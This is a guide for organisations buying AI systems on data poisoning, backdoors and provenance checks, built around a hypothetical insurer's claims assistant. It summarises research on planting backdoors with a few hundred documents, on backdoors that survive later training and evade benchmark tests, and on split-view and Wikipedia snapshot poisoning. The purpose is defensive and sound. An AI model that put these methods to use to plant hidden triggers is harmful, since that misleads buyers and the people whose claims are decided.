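# Questions to ask AI suppliers about training-data integrity, adversarial testing and data provenance

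## How training data is poisoned and what a buyer can observe

Data poisoning is the deliberate addition or alteration of training data to change how the resulting AI model behaves. Some attackers want to wreck the model, while others want it to work well except in a few cases they care about. An organisation that buys an AI system is exposed to whatever was in its training data, which it seldom gets to see. Buyers therefore ask the supplier where the data came from, who could change it, how it was checked, and whether anyone has deliberately attacked the finished system to find its faults. To judge the answers, buyers need to know how poisoning works and which of its effects they can observe.

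A hypothetical insurer buys a claims-triage assistant, a program that reads each new claim and recommends quick payment, normal handling or referral to the fraud team. The supplier built the assistant on a language model from another company, the upstream developer. It trained the model further on 100,000 example claims, some of which it bought from a data broker. Of these companies, the insurer has a contract only with the supplier.

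### Where outside data enters

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, which training adjusts. In the first round, pre-training, the model predicts the next token (a word or a piece of a word) in an enormous amount of general text, and an algorithm adjusts the weights when the prediction is wrong. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), cites an estimate that a model with 520 billion parameters may need 11 trillion tokens of training text.

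Pre-training takes more text than anyone commissions, so developers collect it from the public web. Anyone who can publish a page can therefore write something that may end up in a model. Some public datasets are lists of web addresses rather than the texts themselves, so an attacker can also buy one of the listed domains and replace its content before the next developer downloads it. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) showed with simulated injections that comments posted on other people's pages can reach pre-training data, so an attacker does not need to own a page.

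Fine-tuning comes afterwards and uses a much smaller, selected set of data. A developer may collect ideal answers for the model to imitate, or ask people which of two answers they prefer and train the model on their preferences. Vassilev and colleagues point out that developers sometimes deliberately gather this material from many people, and an attacker could insert poisoned data through any of them. The insurer's assistant was trained for its job at this stage. Some of its 100,000 examples passed through the broker, and through whoever sold to the broker, before they reached the supplier. The text of the claims originally came from claimants.

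Many products also use a retrieval collection, a store of documents that the system searches while it is in use. When a claim arrives, the assistant might look up the relevant policy wording and add it to the model's input alongside the claim. Because this does not change the model's weights, Vassilev and colleagues class tampering with such documents as indirect prompt injection, an attack on the running system by someone who controls what it reads, rather than as data poisoning. The difference matters to a buyer because deleting a bad document removes the fault it caused, whereas a fault from training stays in the weights until somebody retrains or replaces the model.

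Three sets of data shape the insurer's assistant, and different parties are responsible for them. The upstream developer chose the pre-training text, the supplier assembled the fine-tuning examples, and the insurer probably provides the policy wordings itself.

### What attackers try to achieve

The UK AI Security Institute's *Examining backdoor data poisoning at scale* defines poisoning as distributing online content designed to corrupt a model's training data. This definition fits pre-training but doesn't cover the insurer's data broker. The NIST report by Vassilev and colleagues has a broader definition that is more useful to a buyer. It covers any attacker who controls part of the training data by inserting or changing examples, wherever the data is held. The report sorts these attacks mainly by their goal.

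Availability poisoning degrades the whole model until nobody can use it. In an early case, researchers wrote spam containing long runs of words from legitimate mail, and a spam filter trained on these messages started to throw out legitimate mail. An attacker could ruin the insurer's assistant by flipping labels throughout the broker's data, so that honest claims went to the fraud team more or less at random. Simple versions of this attack may require a large percentage of poisoned examples.

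Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, measured how that kind of damage grows. They corrupted a controlled share of the pre-training text and compared each poisoned model with a clean twin on clean test passages. Their yardstick was perplexity, a score that rises as a model gets worse at predicting text. The relative rise Δ roughly followed

Δ ≈ C·ε^a

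where ε is the poisoned share of the data, and C and a vary with the size of the model and the length of training. Doubling the poisoned share multiplies the damage by 2^a. An attacker who wants general damage therefore pays by the percentage, and Halder and colleagues worked with larger shares than researchers who plant hidden behaviours.

Targeted poisoning changes the model's answer on a small number of chosen inputs. An attacker might make the assistant approve claims from one policyholder, or from everyone in one postcode, while handling all other claims normally. Vassilev and colleagues consider these attacks especially hard to defend against, and they cite a proof that any defence against attacks on a whole subgroup has limits.

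A backdoor is a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. In the first demonstration, in 2017, researchers added a small patch to some of a classifier's training images and changed their labels. The classifier then put any image with the patch into the category the researchers had picked. In the insurer's case, someone at the broker could add a few hundred claims in which the name of a certain repair garage always goes with quick payment. The assistant would sort every other claim correctly. Anyone who knew about the garage could write its name on a claim of any kind. This makes a backdoor more flexible than a targeted attack, where the attacker must choose the victims or beneficiaries before training.

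In clean-label poisoning, the attacker supplies training examples but someone else labels them. Claims data fits this pattern, since claimants write the text and the insurer's staff record the decision. Vassilev and colleagues note that clean-label backdoors typically need more poisoned examples than attacks that also control the labels, but assume a more realistic attacker. They also describe model poisoning, which questions about training data alone will not uncover. In this case the attacker alters the model's weights directly, for instance by offering a doctored model for others to build on.

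The NIST taxonomy explicitly excludes data flaws that arise without an adversary, such as inaccuracy, though these can do as much harm as an attack. ITPro's *The hidden cost of data poisoning in machine learning* gives the example of Amazon's facial recognition software, which in 2018 falsely matched 28 members of the US Congress with criminals and disproportionately flagged lawmakers of colour. The article attributes this unintended fault to lopsided training data. A tired labeller's mistakes are scattered, so a larger sample or a second labeller will catch many of them. An attacker chooses examples that all teach the same association and are designed to pass these checks. A supplier with excellent quality control may therefore still have no defence against poisoning.

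People also use "poisoning" loosely, so a buyer who asks about it can get an answer about something else. *Stale-Document Poisoning* (2026), for example, involves no attacker. It tests how outdated documents affect models that could already answer correctly. GPT-5.5 answered at least 92% of the questions correctly on its own in every field, but followed the old document on 74 of 83 medical items and 2 of 18 programming items (a small sample). This may well be the more likely problem for an insurer with superseded policy wordings in its retrieval collection. Microsoft's "AI recommendation poisoning", which ITPro describes, is deliberate but doesn't involve training data. Companies hid prompts in web buttons that offer an AI summary, instructing the reader's assistant to remember a certain brand as a trusted source. Microsoft found 50 such prompts from 31 companies in 60 days of email traffic.

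### The 250-document experiment

Researchers studying the poisoning of pre-training data used to assume that the attacker controls a fixed percentage of it, such as 0.1%. For a large model, that is an unrealistic amount of text, so the growth of datasets alone seemed to offer protection. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption in a joint project of the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute.

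The researchers trained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. Each size got about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently, and they also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. The training sets ranged from 6 to 260 billion tokens. The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through each set. They ran each of the 24 combinations three times, producing 72 models.

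Each poisoned document consisted of ordinary text, then the trigger, then several hundred random tokens. This was meant to teach the model to produce gibberish after the trigger and write normally otherwise. To measure success, the team had each model continue 300 clean passages with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of the continuations. Gibberish has high perplexity, and a gap of more than 50 between the two meant the text was visibly broken.

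The attack's success depended on the number of poisoned documents in the training data rather than their share of it. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked at every model size with 250, and the gap exceeded 200 by the end of training. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest, which had 13 billion parameters. The largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this did not dilute the effect.

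In a second series of tests, the team resumed training an existing open model with 6.9 billion parameters to plant a different behaviour, a switch from English to German after the trigger. They varied the poisoned share between 0.1% and 5%. Again, the attack success rate (the share of trials in which the attacker gets the behaviour) depended on the number of poisoned examples and hardly at all on the percentage.

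The third series is the most relevant to the insurer because it concerned fine-tuning. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger phrase followed them. When they raised the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000, the success rate for a given number of poisoned examples changed very little. The supplier of the claims assistant used 100,000 examples, the top of that range. Refusing harmful requests and sorting claims are different tasks, so the result does not carry over exactly, but it gives the supplier no reason to think that a large number of honest claims would cancel the effect of a few hundred dishonest ones.

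The figure of 250 documents may not apply to every model or attack. It was found for one simple behaviour, producing gibberish, in models of up to 13 billion parameters, which are much smaller than the biggest commercial systems. Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern continues in larger models or holds for more complex behaviour, such as planting flaws in code or getting past safety training, which earlier researchers had found harder to achieve. Anthropic also argues that getting chosen text into a particular developer's dataset is harder for an attacker than producing the number of documents needed.

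Commercial models go through more training after pre-training, and the backdoors that Souly and colleagues planted in pre-training did not survive it. More training on clean text alone also slowly weakened the German-switching backdoor.

Newer work has partly closed that gap. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) poisoned the pre-training text of models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, then trained each model on clean data to work as an agent, which carries out commands on a computer. The backdoor, which made the agent run a command of the attacker's choice, survived this training. They gave the model 32 attempts at each test prompt and counted a success if any attempt produced the command. By that generous measure, with 0.1% of the text poisoned (about 500,000 documents), the largest model reached 92.7% with one kind of trigger and 10.5% with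 another. With 2,500 documents, the weaker trigger still worked, but only on 1.4% of prompts and in a single run. A complex behaviour can therefore survive the whole of training, but an attacker needs far more than 250 documents to make it reliable.

Studies conflict on whether larger models are more vulnerable to poisoning. Hu and colleagues found that they are. With the stronger trigger, the attack's success rate rose from 13.1% in a model with 0.6 billion parameters to 51.9% and then 92.7% in larger models. Graf and colleagues found the reverse when they planted a milder effect, a preference for one company over its rival. After fine-tuning, a model with 65 million parameters kept about 40% of the effect, while one with 709 million kept less than 15%. The two teams planted different things in different ways, so they may both be right. Neither result is strong evidence about commercial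 models many times larger, so a supplier who cites model size as a safeguard, or a critic who cites it as a danger, is extrapolating.

### What the insurer can observe

The insurer can always observe the assistant's outputs. It can run last year's claims through the assistant, compare the recommendations with its staff's decisions, and repeat the comparison every month. This should detect a good deal of ordinary bad data, as well as availability poisoning, which Vassilev and colleagues describe as usually detectable through standard accuracy figures.

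The same test is close to useless for detecting backdoors. Souly and colleagues compared a poisoned model with its clean original on eight standard benchmarks, and no score differed by more than one percentage point. Hu and colleagues report an average score of 58.5% for their poisoned 4-billion-parameter models just after pre-training and 58.3% for the clean one. Attackers want a poisoned model to score normally, because a model that performs badly in general attracts attention.

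The insurer is unlikely to find the trigger by trial and error. If the attacker picked a three-word phrase from a vocabulary of 50,000 words, there are 125 trillion possibilities. Trying phrases similar to the trigger may not help either. In Souly and colleagues' fine-tuning experiments, such phrases rarely set off the behaviour. In their German-switching experiments, some similar phrases did work right after the poisoning, but further clean training soon put an end to that while much of the backdoor remained. The insurer may notice a backdoor by watching the assistant in daily use and having a person review the quick payments, but only after somebody has used the backdoor.

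Buyers can sometimes examine a model's weights, because some developers publish them for anyone to download. Others keep the weights private and let customers send queries over the internet. The insurer might find that the upstream model is public but the supplier's fine-tuned version is not. Researchers have built scanners that search finished models for signs of a backdoor. But the weights are several billion numbers with no list of the documents that shaped them, so an ordinary buyer cannot tell from them where the model came from.

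The insurer can inspect its own retrieval collection line by line. It may also obtain documents about the training data from the supplier, such as a description of the datasets, test results or a contract with the broker. The supplier has an interest in the sale, so how much the insurer can rely on these documents depends on whether evidence supports them.

The insurer will almost never see the training data. The upstream developer treats its dataset as a trade secret, the broker's licence may forbid the supplier to pass examples on, and claims contain other people's medical and financial details. Even with access, the insurer would struggle to find poisoned documents. Graf and colleagues describe pre-training sets as too large for people to scrutinise. In the 250-document experiment, the largest training set held some 155 million documents if the clean ones were as long as the poisoned ones,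 about 1,680 tokens on average. A random sample of one million would contain one or two of the 250 poisoned documents. A reader would then have to recognise them, which is easy with gibberish but much harder with a plausible claim that names a garage.

The insurer therefore has to rely on asking questions, mostly about how other people handled the data: who could write to the dataset, what they compared it with, which examples they removed and what records they kept. The supplier can answer these questions for its own 100,000 examples, at least from the time they arrived from the broker. It usually knows no more than the insurer about the pre-training text, and has to pass those questions to the upstream developer.

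## What the standard supplier questionnaires ask

The insurer can draw on questionnaires and checklists that public bodies and industry groups have published for buyers of AI systems. A supplier with many customers has probably answered one of them already. Five of these show the range, from a form that omits poisoning to a catalogue with an entry devoted to it.

### Five instruments and who can read them

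The GovAI Coalition's *FactSheet for AI Systems* is a form with about two dozen open questions for the supplier to answer. The City of San José founded the coalition in 2023 for public agencies that buy AI, and over 850 agencies were members by August 2025. The coalition released the form in March 2024 (Carnegie Endowment, 2024). In an earlier version, the *AI FactSheet for Third Party Systems*, it told suppliers that it would keep their answers in a registry and might make them public. A supplier who expects an answer to become public will leave out details that could help an attacker, so the insurer may learn more from a private reply.

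The Cloud Security Alliance (CSA), a non-profit that writes security standards, publishes a catalogue of security measures called the AI Controls Matrix. It contains 247 measures, or "controls", in 18 subject areas (Bregkou, *AI Controls Matrix v1.1*, 2026). A companion document that anyone can download, the CSA's *AI Consensus Assessments Initiative Questionnaire (AI-CAIQ) v1.1* (2026), turns these controls into 320 questions.

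A supplier can also publish its answers in the Cloud Security Alliance (CSA) registry, so the insurer should look there before sending a questionnaire. The CSA's *STAR Registry Listing for AI Hub* (2025) covers a product close to the insurer's own, since AI Hub is part of OneShield's insurance software and its uses include claims. OneShield assessed itself with version 1.0.2 of the questionnaire, the version the registry accepted at the time, according to the CSA's *Filling in the AI‑CAIQ* (2025). The CSA has since revised the questions, so a buyer should check which version a supplier answered and when.

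Shared Assessments, a membership organisation for people who manage supplier risk, sells the Standardized Information Gathering (SIG) questionnaire. Only members and subscribers can see the questions. The *SIG EV Questionnaire* page lists a corporate licence at $7,000 a year and includes AI among 21 subject areas. Shared Assessments released the 2026 edition in September 2025. It moved the questionnaire from an Excel workbook to a website in March 2026 and says the content stayed the same (Shared Assessments, 2026).

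The other two instruments are guidance for the buyer. The Health Sector Coordinating Council's *Third-Party AI Risk and Supply Chain Transparency Guide* (2026) comes from a coalition of US healthcare organisations that includes health insurers. It covers every stage from deciding whether to use AI to the end of the contract, and an appendix gives example questions for suppliers. The Australian Signals Directorate, Australia's cyber security agency, published the much shorter *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2025), which gives a "key question" for each risk it describes.

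| Instrument | Owner | Date | Form of answer | Is evidence required? | Is poisoning named? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI FactSheet | GovAI Coalition | First released March 2024 | Free text | Only where a study of bias or accuracy exists, and then as a request to see it | No |
| AI-CAIQ v1.1 | Cloud Security Alliance | June 2026 | Yes/no, with a section for justification | The form has a section for it | Yes, in the matching control |
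| SIG, 2026 edition | Shared Assessments | September 2025; web version March 2026 | Closed to non-subscribers | Closed to non-subscribers | Not in the public description |
| Third-party AI risk guide | Health Sector Coordinating Council | April 2026 | Checklist for the buyer, with example questions | Lists documents and test results to obtain | Yes |
| AI supply chain guidance | Australian Signals Directorate | October 2025 | Open questions, with no form to return | No | Yes |

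### Questions about poisoning

The GovAI Coalition comes closest to the subject when it asks, "How does the AI system handle outliers?" An outlier is an unusual case, so a supplier can answer in full just by describing how the assistant treats a claim for an exceptionally large sum. The coalition also asks how often the supplier adds data to the training set, and whether decisions that a user has overruled feed back into the system. These two questions are more useful than they look, because the answers show the insurer where new data can enter after the sale. If staff corrections become training examples, for instance, anyone who can make corrections can poison the assistant.

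The Cloud Security Alliance (CSA) has a separate control for data poisoning, DSP-21, which requires measures to "prevent data poisoning in AI models and continuously detect such". Its *Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* list ten things for an auditor to verify under this control, including access controls, encryption, staff training and a plan for responding to a poisoning incident.

Much of that list would not help against a dishonest employee at the insurer's data broker. Encryption and access controls keep outsiders from altering data the supplier holds, but the employee would alter it before delivery. Only the checks on data sources, data quality and unusual patterns could catch the poisoned examples, and the CSA sets no pass mark even for those. An auditor can confirm that the supplier checks for anomalies without finding out what share of poisoned examples the checks would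 catch.

The Australian Signals Directorate asks, "How do you ensure your training data has not been maliciously tampered with?" It asks separately about low-quality or biased data, which it notes is not an intentional attack. This separation is worth copying because a supplier asked about both at once can answer only the easier part. The directorate also asks how the reader can be sure that nobody has maliciously modified the model itself, which covers tampering with the weights that a question about data would miss.

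The Health Sector Coordinating Council's list of things to assess includes "Data poisoning and adversarial input controls". Adversarial inputs are designed to fool a finished model, so this entry combines an attack on training with an attack on the running system. An insurer that uses the list should split the entry into two questions. Otherwise a supplier may answer by describing only its input filter, which does nothing about what the model has already learned.

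An outsider can judge the SIG only by its publisher's description. The SIG maps its questions to ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI within an organisation. Shared Assessments' *2026 SIG Workbook* says this mapping covers data collection and model training and helps buyers assess fairness, transparency and accountability. The SIG may still include a question on poisoning, but an insurer should not buy it on that assumption.

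### Questions about where the data came from

The GovAI Coalition opens its questions on training data with "How was the AI system trained? What data was used?" and goes on to ask, "Was all training data legally obtained and its use fully licensed?" The insurer's supplier could truthfully say yes, since it bought the claims from a broker under contract. But a licence doesn't show who changed the data or when, which the insurer needs to know to assess the risk of poisoning.

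The CSA asks for much more. Its provenance control, DSP-20, requires the supplier to document and trace its data sources, and auditors check that the records include every transformation of the training data. A related control, DSP-23, requires numbered versions of each dataset and restrictions on who can change it. However, under DSP-20 the supplier has to make its data sources available "according to legal and regulatory requirements", so where no law gives the insurer a right to see them, the supplier can refuse to show them and still comply.

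The Health Sector Coordinating Council asks for "Data traceability from source to model output" and for an AI bill of materials, a list of the models, datasets and outside services in a product. In the insurer's case, this list should name the upstream developer and the broker. The council also recommends contract terms requiring the supplier to give notice when the training data or model architecture changes. Without these terms, an answer that was accurate at signing may describe a model the supplier has since replaced.

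Suppliers often answer these questions by pointing to checksums, which are short values computed from a file that change if the file changes. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that checking a checksum only confirms that the data matches what the source published. If someone at the broker poisoned the claims before the broker computed the checksum, the check will still pass.

### Questions about testing

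All four openly available instruments cover testing, but not the same kind of testing. The GovAI Coalition asks, "Under what conditions has the system been tested?" This question is about ordinary performance, so a supplier can answer it well even if no one has ever tested the system against attacks.

The Australian Signals Directorate recommends running live models periodically and comparing their outputs with expected or historical results. This is the same test as replaying last year's claims, and it also misses backdoors.

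The Health Sector Coordinating Council tells buyers to review the results of penetration tests, in which hired specialists try to break into a company's computer systems. A clean result is evidence that the supplier's network is secure, but not that the training examples the broker delivered by agreement are sound.

The Cloud Security Alliance (CSA) gives adversarial testing, which means attacking the AI system on purpose to find failures, less prominence in its material than poisoning. For companies that train models, it is the last check under a general heading on data protection by design. The auditor verifies that the company attacks its models during development and not only at the end. Under the CSA's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for AI Customers (AIC)* (2026), the insurer, as the buyer, should also ensure that regular tests include "adversarial scenarios" and should not rely solely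 on its provider's audits.

### How the form of a question shapes the answer

Two suppliers with very different defences can give the same answer to a vague enough question, so what the insurer learns depends partly on the kind of reply it asks for.

Yes/no questions are the easiest to answer and to compare across twenty suppliers. The CSA gives "Are audit policies reviewed annually?" as an example of the kind it uses. But a "yes" can mean anything from a serious programme to a paragraph in a policy that nobody reads, and the employee filling in the form has every reason to interpret the question as generously as honesty allows. A "no" is much more informative. Yes/no questions work best on narrow facts, such as whether the broker's staff could still change the examples after delivery. They also produce a plain statement the insurer can put into the contract.

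Free-text questions make the supplier explain its practices, and a knowledgeable reader can often tell from the answer whether the writer understands the problem. But the supplier also chooses what to cover. If the reply leaves out the broker, the insurer cannot tell whether the supplier has no check on the broker's data or the writer didn't think to mention it. Skilled writing can also make a weak practice sound strong, and the supplier may send the same polished paragraph to every customer.

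A request for a document requires the supplier to hand something over, ideally something its staff produced during the work, before anyone asked for it. A record, such as a dated log of the examples that a check removed, is harder to produce after the fact than a policy, which sets out what employees are supposed to do and which a supplier can write in an afternoon. A supplier could still forge a record, though, or send the log for a different dataset.

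Unlike the other forms, a measured result shows how well a defence works. The GovAI Coalition uses this form for ordinary performance, asking for the current level on each metric. A number is only useful if the supplier also states what it counted, which version of the system it tested and how many trials it ran. For example, a screening check that flags nothing would be 99% accurate if only 1% of the test examples were poisoned.

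The CSA's questionnaire pairs 320 yes/no questions with a section where the supplier justifies its answers and provides evidence. A buyer who receives a completed copy should read that section first, because if it is empty, the yes/no answers are unsupported.

### One question asked in four ways

Suppose the insurer first asks, "Do you protect against data poisoning?" The supplier answers yes, which is defensible because it restricts access to the training folder and checks incoming data for duplicates. The insurer still doesn't know whether either measure would stop someone at the broker from planting the garage backdoor.

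A free-text version of the question could be: "Suppose an employee of your data broker added 250 false claims linking one repair garage to quick payment. Describe each step at which you might notice, and what you would do then." A stock paragraph is less likely to answer this, because the question specifies the attacker, the route and the effect. It also avoids doubt about what "poisoning" means. The Australian Signals Directorate cites research from 2025 in which around 25% of organisations had been victims of AI data poisoning, but it doesn't say what those organisations counted as poisoning. The insurer would learn more from an admitted weakness than from a confident general statement. For example, a supplier might reply that it compares each delivery with earlier ones and would probably notice a new garage with hundreds of claims, but not one that already had a long history.

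The insurer could ask for a document by writing, "Please send the screening log for the 100,000 examples used to train the version we are buying. It should show the date of each check, what the check looked for, how many examples it removed and who approved any exceptions." If the log contains other people's claims, the supplier can black out the text and leave the dates and counts. A supplier that never kept a log will have to say so or send its policy instead, and the insurer should treat a policy sent in place of the log as a sign that no log exists.

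The request for a measured result takes the most work: "Add 250 claims of this kind, with an invented garage, to a copy of your training data. Run your normal screening and train the assistant on what remains. Report how many of the 250 the screening removed, how many genuine claims it removed by mistake, and how often the assistant recommends quick payment on 100 new claims with and without the garage's name."

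In this example, the supplier agrees and reports that the screening removed 180 of the planted claims, along with 2,000 of the 100,000 genuine ones. Those results sound respectable, with 72% of the planted claims caught at a false-positive rate (the share of clean examples wrongly flagged) of 2%. The assistant then recommended quick payment for 61 of the 100 test claims when they contained the garage's name and for 9 when they did not. The name still led to 52 more quick-payment recommendations, although the 70 planted claims that got through made up only about 0.07% of the remaining data. These figures are invented, but they fit Souly and colleagues' fine-tuning results. The supplier could also have truthfully answered yes to the original question.

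A test like this measures only one attack, and a supplier that designs its own test may plant something its screening is sure to find, so the insurer should choose the pattern and ask the supplier to keep it from the people who run the screening. The supplier also has to pay to retrain the assistant, and it can run the test only on its own 100,000 examples, not on the upstream developer's pre-training text. The insurer should therefore ask every version of the question twice, once about each set of data, and accept "we don't know" as an answer about the pre-training text.

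A buyer cannot ask for a measured result on every point. The Health Sector Coordinating Council suggests matching the effort to the harm a system could do. Every supplier would get a few essential questions, with an enhanced assessment for medium- or high-impact systems and a comprehensive one for critical systems. The council rates fraud detection that automatically denies claims as high impact, and systems that support a decision while a person reviews every output as medium. The claims assistant's rating depends largely on whether anyone reviews its quick-payment recommendations before the money goes out. Under either rating, the council suggests that the insurer go beyond the essential questions.

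## Questions about data provenance and integrity records

A supplier that claims to know its training data should be able to produce a provenance record, which sets out where a dataset came from and who changed it, how and when. Buyers seldom get one. McCormack, Huyskes and colleagues (2025), in *Trust and Transparency in AI*, interviewed 15 professionals in Ireland and the UK whose employers use AI in their core business. Ten described having to take other companies' compliance on blind faith. The sample was small and came from the researchers' own networks, but the insurer is in the same position with the broker and the upstream developer. A provenance record would leave it with less to take on faith, though how much less depends on who started the record and when.

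### How a supplier makes the record

The record starts when data arrives. Suppose the broker delivers 40,000 claims on 3 March. The supplier logs the source, the date, the licence and the name of the employee who took delivery. The broker got the claims from somebody else, so a careful supplier also asks which insurers they came from. For text from the web, the log needs the address of each page and the time of download.

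The supplier then computes a content hash (a checksum designed to resist tampering), and an employee digitally signs the entry with a private key that only she holds. Anyone with the matching public key can check that she signed the entry and that nobody has altered it since.

Developers rarely train on a file exactly as it arrived. The supplier removes duplicates, screens out suspicious claims and merges the rest with data from elsewhere. Each step produces a new file with a new hash, so the supplier adds a row with both values and the name of the person responsible. Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprints of Trust*, a proposal from the software company Red Hat, would also record the systems and cleaning scripts involved, which would help someone else to repeat the step. The last row ties the final training set to the weights of a numbered version of the assistant. In the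 insurer's case, the record might look like this, with invented hashes cut to four characters:

| Date | Step | Hash before | Hash after | Signed by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 March | Broker delivers 40,000 claims | none | 9f2c | Data manager |
| 5 March | Script removes 900 duplicates | 9f2c | 41ab | Engineer A |
| 9 March | Screening removes 1,100 claims | 41ab | d07e | Engineer B |
| 10 March | Merger with 62,000 claims from other sources | d07e, 58c1 | e3f4 | Engineer A |
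| 12 March | Training produces version 2.1 of the assistant | e3f4 | 6b35 (weights) | Engineer A |

The insurer can check much of this without seeing any claims. Each row should start from the hash that ended the previous row, and the counts should add up to the 100,000 examples the supplier says it used. The 62,000 other claims need their own rows, ending in 58c1. The weights in use should have the hash 6b35; otherwise, the record belongs to a different version. If the assistant runs only on the supplier's servers, the insurer has to trust the supplier to check the weights' hash.

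A supplier could also invent the whole table after the insurer asks for it. To guard against this, *Trustworthy AI LLM Scalability Risk Index (LSRI)* (2026) suggests that the developer enter the hashes of its datasets in a transparency log before training starts. The log accepts new entries but no changes to old ones. If someone outside the company keeps the log, the insurer can see that the hashes existed before training started. A hash of a large file doesn't reveal the claims inside it, so the broker's licence shouldn't be an obstacle.

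### What a hash can and cannot catch

SHA-256, a widely used hash function, computes a 64-character value from any file. The value begins 2cf24dba for a file containing only the word "hello" and 185f8db3 for one containing only "Hello". Changing one letter gives a completely different value, and nobody has found a practical way to make two different files with the same value.

Suppose an employee of the supplier opens the merged file on 11 March and changes the decision on one claim from "fraud team" to "quick payment". The next morning, the training program computes the file's hash, gets a value other than e3f4 and stops. It would stop whether one of the 100,000 claims had been changed or 50,000 of them.

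The same check would miss the garage backdoor. If an employee of the broker adds the 250 false claims on 2 March, the day before delivery, the broker hashes a file that already contains them, and the supplier's hash on arrival matches. Unless the screening happens to remove the false claims, they stay in the file through every later step. The assistant then has a backdoor even though each row of the record is accurate and the signatures are genuine.

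The insurer therefore learns more from the date of the first hash than from the number of later hashes. If the insurers that originally handled the claims had hashed them before selling them, the broker's employee could not have added anything unnoticed. Someone who can change both the file and its recorded hash can hide the change, so the signatures matter, and the record belongs where the people handling the data cannot edit it.

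One hash for a whole dataset also doesn't show which example changed. A supplier can instead hash each claim separately, combine the hashes in pairs, and repeat until a single value remains. This structure is called a Merkle tree. With 100,000 claims, the supplier can prove that a given claim was in the training set by showing that claim and about 17 hashes. An auditor could use this to examine a random sample of claims and confirm that each belongs to the recorded dataset, while the rest stay private.

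### Web pages that change after someone lists them

Hashes are most useful where data might change between one viewing and the next. This happens on a very large scale with datasets from the web. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, studied ten image datasets that list web addresses with captions or names. Users have to download the pictures from those addresses, sometimes years later, when some of the domains have expired. An attacker can buy an expired domain and swap the pictures, which Carlini and colleagues call split-view poisoning.

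For $60 a year, an attacker could have bought enough lapsed domains to control at least 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 pictures. With $1,000, the share ranged from about 0.01% of the largest datasets to about 0.6% of FaceScrub, a small, old collection of faces (the study gives slightly different figures in different places). Older datasets are more exposed because more of their domains have lapsed, but new ones are exposed too. An attacker with $1,000 could have bought control of 0.1% of COYO-700M on the day it came out, because some domains had lapsed during the nearly one year its publisher took to collect the addresses.

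The researchers bought six expired domains for each dataset and logged the requests to see whether anyone would download the poisoned pictures. They counted more than 800 downloads in six months that an attacker could have poisoned. They also tested the effect on their own model by replacing 1,000 pictures in a local copy of LAION-400M, or 0.00025% of the dataset, and leaving the captions unchanged. In 60% of cases the model then put a chosen image in the category the researchers wanted. They searched CC3M and LAION-400M for signs that someone had already done this and found none.

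Carlini and colleagues recommended that publishers add a SHA-256 hash of each picture to their lists, so that users can discard any picture that no longer matches. The publishers of six datasets did so: CC3M, CC12M, LAION-400M and three parts of the larger LAION-5B. The researchers also added a hash check to img2dataset, the most popular download tool, but users have to switch it on. Users do not always check hashes. Two older datasets, PubFig and FaceScrub, had come with hashes before the study, but nearly all the third-party download tools for them ignored the hashes.

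Developers have a reason to leave the hash check off, because a strict check can discard many harmless pictures. Of the 3.3 million pictures originally in CC3M, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hash. Websites often resize and re-encode pictures, which changes the hash just as an attack would. A developer who applied the check strictly would lose 1.8 million pictures, most of them probably harmless. "Perceptual" hashes tolerate small edits and would save many of these, but an attacker can design a poisoned picture to pass such a check. If a supplier answers only that the dataset comes with hashes, the insurer still needs to know whether the upstream developer checked them, how many items failed and whether the developer trained on those items anyway.

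These figures date from 2023, and prices and datasets have since changed. Three datasets that appeared after the study's first release still lacked hashes. The original LAION-5B is no longer available because it contained child sexual abuse material and other unsafe content. A filtered subset has replaced it, according to *Uncovering Conceptual Blindspots in Generative Image Models Using Sparse Autoencoders* (2025). A developer that trained on the original and kept no hashes of its own may now struggle to show what data it used.

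Carlini and colleagues also describe an attack that hashes do not stop. Wikipedia publishes snapshots at fixed times, and many developers train on these rather than on the live site. An attacker who edits an article just before it is copied gets the edit into the snapshot, even if a volunteer reverts it ten minutes later. The researchers estimated that an attacker could poison 6.5% of English Wikipedia this way, leaving aside obstacles such as bans on the attacker's accounts. Everyone who later downloaded the snapshot would get the poisoned text, and the hash would still be valid.

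Waiting is the better defence here. The researchers calculated that waiting a day instead of five minutes before finalising an article would raise the share of bad edits that volunteers catch from 50% to 90%. The collection date in a provenance record is useful for this reason, because a developer that knows which snapshot it took can compare it with a later one and see which edits did not last.

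### What the security agencies recommend

Several governments have drawn on this research. In May 2025, the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) issued *AI Data Security* with the US National Security Agency and four other American, British and New Zealand agencies. The guidance repeats the $60 and 6.5% figures and calls both attacks viable threats. It recommends using authoritative sources where possible, checking a dataset for malicious material before accepting it, and signing it on arrival. If a dataset is published as a list of web addresses, the guidance advises the publisher to attach hashes and re-download the material from time to time, and the user to discard whatever fails the hash check.

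The agencies want the person who makes a change to sign it digitally, as in the table above. They recommend new signature methods that should withstand quantum computers, which may one day break the older ones. The supplier should keep its data in a signed database that accepts only additions and records every lasting change as a new entry. It should check the database's certificate before each training run and, if the check fails, abort the run and audit the whole database. The agencies also recommend certified storage devices and secure enclaves, which are isolated areas of a computer where other programs cannot interfere with the data.

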